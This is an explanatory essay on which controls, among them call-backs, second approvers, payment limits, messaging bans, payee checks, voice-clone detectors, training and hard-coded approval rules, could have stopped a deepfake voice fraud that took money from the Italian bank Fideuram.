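A call-back can still fail if the person checking uses the number in the message or replies in the same chat, since both lead to the fraudsters. The real executive may also be on a plane and unreachable before the deadline, so the rule has to be that nobody pays without confirmation. Criminals can also take over a genuine number by persuading the phone company to move it to a new SIM card. Calling the executive's office as well would cover that risk.

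This check is most likely to fail because nobody makes the call. Molesini thought a lawyer he knew had already confirmed the order, and someone who is convinced sees no reason to check. It is therefore safer to have the treasury make the call than the executive who brings the order.

To verify the order, the treasury would have had to call Messina, because Molesini would have confirmed it in good faith. The head of treasury could also have asked his counterpart at Intesa. If Fideuram paid €95 million on Intesa's behalf, Intesa would owe it that sum, and both treasuries would need to record the debt and agree when to settle it. Asking how to record the debt would have exposed the fraud without revealing anything about the supposed purchase.

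### A second approver

*Dual authorisation* requires two people to check and approve a payment independently. Often one employee enters the payment and another compares it with the supporting documents before releasing it. This catches typing errors and makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal.

At Fideuram, the fraudsters supplied the supporting documents. *Chủ tịch ngân hàng lớn nhất nước Ý bị AI deepfake lừa* (Long Văn, 2026) reports that they used 11 documents with forged signatures. A second employee who compared the account numbers on the screen with those on the law firm's letterhead would have found that they matched.

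Two people handled the order at Fideuram, but the head of treasury relied on the chairman. Suppose, for illustration, that a first approver misses 10 out of 100 fraudulent orders. If a second approver is equally careful and checks independently, only one of those 10 gets through. If the second approver simply follows the first eight times out of ten, about eight get through, so the second signature adds little protection. At Pathé's Dutch business, two executives also considered the false request and still paid.

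The second approver should therefore not report to the first, and should get information from a different source. Legalmondo's *Digital fraud* recommends requiring another director's signature on payments above a set limit. Fideuram's chief executive, Lino Mainolfi, was the obvious choice to give that signature. If the false message to the head of treasury came in Mainolfi's name, asking the real Mainolfi to approve the payment in the bank's own system would have exposed the impostor at once.

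The fraudsters could have tried to deceive Mainolfi too, but they would have needed another private number and another believable approach, and he might have called Messina. Each additional person they have to deceive makes the fraud harder, if that person is free to ask questions.

Digital signatures would have made the papers harder to forge. Anyone can paste a picture of a signature into a document, but a digital signature is made with a secret key, and software can check in seconds whether the key belongs to the right person. Italian companies already use digital signatures widely, but the signatures help only if staff refuse a scanned one when they expect a digital one.

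### Limits and delays

A limit on the total is better than a limit on each payment, which would have been easy to avoid because the fraudsters split the money into 11 parts. If the treasury had needed Mainolfi's approval to send more than €10 million a week to new payees, Monday's payment would have gone through, but someone would have had to ask him before the week's total passed €10 million.

A delay for new foreign payees may achieve little by itself. If Fideuram had held every such payment for 48 hours, Monday's would have reached Portugal on Wednesday, and Tuesday's and Wednesday's would have left on Thursday and Friday. In Williams's account, the first warning came from Banco BPI, which had seen the money arrive. That warning would probably have moved to Friday as well, so the result would have been much the same.

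The delay would have given people at Fideuram and Intesa more time to discover the fraud, but it would have helped only if someone had used that time. A bank can use a delay by releasing the first payment and holding the rest of the deal until the new payee's bank has had a few days to react. If Banco BPI had still sent its warning, Fideuram would have had only €4.98 million at risk. But Banco BPI might not have sent it, because the pattern may have looked suspicious only after Tuesday's payments.

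Another check is to alert more people to each payment. Citi's *AI Deepfake Fraud Defense Framework* (2026) describes a payment system for Citi's corporate clients that can alert all authorised users to every outgoing payment. If a similar alert had reached another manager on Monday evening, and that manager had asked about it before Tuesday's transfers, the bank could have saved about €90 million. But managers who receive hundreds of alerts a day soon stop reading them, so a bank would need to limit the alerts to large payments to new payees.

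With more time, someone could also have asked whether the payments suited their purpose. Williams describes the deal as the purchase of an international bank. EU supervisors have up to 60 working days to assess anyone who wants to buy a tenth or more of a bank, and many other countries have similar procedures. A buyer normally pays the seller under a signed contract, on an agreed date. Eleven payments over three days to companies in Portugal and Hong Kong did not fit that pattern. The fraudsters could have called the payments deposits or fees, but a lawyer in Fideuram's legal department would probably have asked for the contract.

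Fideuram could also have monitored its own payments as banks monitor customers' accounts. It knew less than Banco BPI about the company that received the money, but it could see a series of large payments to several companies within two days. An automatic rule could have paused those payments for review, regardless of the chairman's opinion of the deal.

### A ban on orders by messaging app

A bank can tell its staff to ignore any payment order that begins with a text message, whoever appears to have sent it. Staff then don't have to judge whether the message is genuine. Under this rule, even Messina would have had to request the money through the proper channel.

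At Fideuram, the ban would have applied to Molesini as soon as the first message arrived. It might not have stopped the treasury, which received its order from the real chairman, possibly in a meeting or by email. The rule therefore has to cover how a request began, and staff have to ask about that. If Williams is right that the head of treasury also received a WhatsApp message, a ban would have given him a reason to refuse too.

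Fraudsters would respond to the ban by starting with an email or a phone call, but it would still remove a channel on which the bank can't flag outside senders. Legalmondo recommends flagging them in email, but that would not have helped with the false lawyer, because genuine emails from a law firm also come from outside the bank.

Getting people to obey is harder. In September 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced combined penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff, including supervisors and senior executives, had discussed business on personal devices without keeping the required records. They did so even though the firms had written policies, large compliance departments and good reason to fear their regulator.

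### The question that stopped the Ferrari fraud

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages in the name of its chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that they came from an unfamiliar number, mentioned a big acquisition, asked for discretion and promised a confidentiality agreement from a lawyer. A caller who convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent then said he was using another phone because the matter was so confidential. He said the deal might run into problems connected with China and required a currency transaction.

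The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone in the voice, apologised and said he needed to identify the caller. He asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

The story was very close to the one that deceived Molesini 19 months later, so Italian executives already had a public example of both the method and a defence. Molesini could have asked the supposed Nastasi where they had last met or who else had been there, because someone can clone a voice from an interview without knowing such private details.

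Such a question works best if the answer has never been written down. Criminals may learn about a book recommendation from someone's emails, or about a holiday from social media. The real person may also forget the answer or be offended, so an evasive reply isn't proof of fraud, but it should lead to a call-back.

The Ferrari executive asked his question because he was already suspicious. No report describes Molesini as having doubts, and people rarely test a friend whose voice sounds right. A code word doesn't depend on suspicion if everyone has to give it before discussing a payment. But people forget words they hardly ever use, and one that many executives share will eventually leak. A question is useful to someone who is uneasy on the phone, but a bank should not make it the main defence for its treasury.

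### Would checking the payee's name have helped?

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer *verification of payee*. Before a customer makes a transfer in euros, their bank sends the payee's name and account number to the receiving bank. That bank replies that the name matches, nearly matches or does not match the account. The customer sees the result and can still make the transfer, even if the name does not match.

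The rule applies to euro transfers within the EU, so it would probably not have covered payments to China or Hong Kong. EU law does not require a bank in Hong Kong to answer such a request, so the €42.6 million sent to Goldspring's account there would have gone out without this check.

The Portuguese payments were within the EU, and Portugal uses the euro, but the rule exempts transfers that settle through large-value payment systems, which banks often use for sums of several million euros. The reports don't specify how Fideuram sent the money.

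The check would probably not have stopped the Portuguese payments anyway. It is designed to catch payments to an account that belongs to someone other than the intended recipient, as when criminals replace the account number on a builder's invoice. Fideuram was told to pay Vertentarticulada and, according to Williams, paid an account that belonged to Vertentarticulada. The receiving bank would have confirmed the name, and the head of treasury might have taken the match as further proof that the deal was real.

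### Can software detect a cloned voice?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fake calls are rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, one of which is fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls. The detector would probably catch the fake, but it would also flag about 200 genuine calls, so only about 0.5% of flagged calls would be fake.

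Staff who find nothing wrong with 100 flagged calls in a row will start to ignore the flags. The bank can reduce this problem by using the detector only on calls about large payments. If one in 100 of those calls is fake, the same detector gives about two false alarms for each fake it catches.

False alarms are tolerable if the response is quick. Two hundred call-backs of five minutes each take about 17 hours, a small amount of work to avoid a loss of €39.5 million. But a bank willing to make these calls could make them for every large payment and not need the detector.

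The bigger danger is false reassurance. Suppose a banker thinks there is a 50% chance that a caller is fake, and the detector raises no alarm. The chance is still about 5%, which on €95 million is an expected loss of almost €5 million. Paying because the software had found nothing, without making a phone call to check, would be a large risk.

These calculations assume that the detector works as well in a bank as in its tests, which is doubtful. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio in many languages. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random genuine clip. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. For open-source audio detectors, it was 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, enough to bring a nearly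 perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but did not match human forensic analysts.

Detectors learn the traces that particular cloning systems leave, so a new system can defeat them. A poor phone line can hide those traces from both software and listeners. The online clips were not live telephone calls to bankers, and both detectors and voice-cloning systems have probably improved since 2024.

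A detector would also have needed access to the call. Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall'ad di Intesa* (2026), which reproduces the opening of an Il Fatto Quotidiano article, describes a voice on a WhatsApp call, although other accounts mention only a telephone. If it was a WhatsApp call, software on the bank's telephone lines could not have analysed the voice, because WhatsApp encrypts calls between the two phones. The detector would have had to run on Molesini's mobile, which raises questions about recording a chairman's private conversations.

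### Does training work?

Banks discuss training more than any other defence. In FS-ISAC's *Collaboration is the key to fighting cyber fraud in Italy*, Romano Stasi of ABI Lab, the Italian banking industry's research centre, describes investment in customer education, cybersecurity and AI tools, and funny commercials. Intesa also advises its corporate clients. According to Intesa Sanpaolo, its head of cybersecurity and anti-fraud, Matteo Feraboli, explained the persuasive techniques behind digital fraud at an event in Rome for finance directors and treasurers.

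The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks to give all employees and senior managers security awareness training. None of the main reports mentions what training Molesini or the head of treasury had received.

Large experiments suggest that ordinary training has little effect. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month experiment on more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. The researchers sent them ten rounds of simulated phishing emails and trained some of those who fell for one. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

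*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found much the same among 12,511 people at an American financial technology company. Training did not significantly change how often they clicked on false links or reported them. The quality of the email mattered more, and click rates rose from 7% for easy fakes to 15% for hard ones. A power of attorney forged for a single target is at the hard end of that scale.

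Both experiments used mass emails. A €95 million order from a chief executive might make people more careful, or more obedient. Employees may fear for their jobs if they refuse an order, whereas clicking on a link takes only a second, so results about clicking don't apply directly to orders like this one.

Training may do more good if it teaches a procedure instead of a list of warning signs. A treasurer who has practised calling the parent's treasury before every large unusual payment doesn't need to recognise a fake. A bank can also test this training easily by sending its treasury a false order and seeing whether anyone calls the parent.

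### What the checks would cost

Delaying such deals costs less than their urgency suggests. At an interest rate of 2%, holding €95 million for one day costs about €5,200. A one-day hold on payments of this size would therefore be worth the interest if it prevented one loss like Fideuram's missing €39.5 million in about every 7,600 cases.

Besides costing interest, a delay may lose the buyer a deal worth far more, and a bank that often pays late will annoy the people it deals with. But most large purchases take weeks to arrange, so the treasury can usually check the payees before the closing date. Payments that must leave within hours are rare enough for Messina to confirm each one in a two-minute phone call.

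Checks also take attention, and if Messina had to confirm every payment by every Intesa subsidiary, he would soon hand the task to an assistant or approve payments without scrutiny. Call-backs to the head of the group should therefore apply only to large payments that are also unusual in another way, for example because they go to a new payee or country, or were requested outside the normal channel. Fideuram's 11 payments appear to have met several of these conditions.

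### Making the rules apply to the chairman

Any of these checks can fail if the most senior person involved can waive it. Euronext's *CEO fraud in the age of AI* recommends that everyone feel comfortable challenging a request, even one that appears to come from a senior leader. This is good advice, but an experiment with nurses shows how hard it can be to follow.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules prohibited telephone orders, but 21 of the nurses set out to give the drug before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would have refused.

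Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. This time only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Because both conditions changed at once, the results don't show how much each contributed, but they suggest that people resist an improper order more easily when they understand the risk and can ask someone else. If Williams is right about the demand for secrecy at Fideuram, it took away the chance to ask someone else.

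A bank can make refusal easier by building the rule into its payment system. If the software can't release a large payment to a new payee until someone at the parent company approves it, the head of treasury doesn't have to contradict the chairman, because he can truthfully say that he is unable to send the money. The system needs an administrator whom the chairman can't order to switch the rule off, such as one who answers to the risk department.

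Letting senior people override such a rule would let through the payments that most need checking, because a fraudster will imitate an urgent, secret order from the top. Emergencies are the usual argument for allowing overrides, but it would be safer to handle them by making the checks faster without reducing them, for example by keeping someone at Intesa on call to confirm payments at any hour.

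Messina could, at no cost, tell every subsidiary that he will never order a payment by WhatsApp, that staff should refuse if he seems to, and that he won't hold it against anyone who keeps him waiting. An employee who doubted an order that appeared to come from him would then already have his permission to refuse it.
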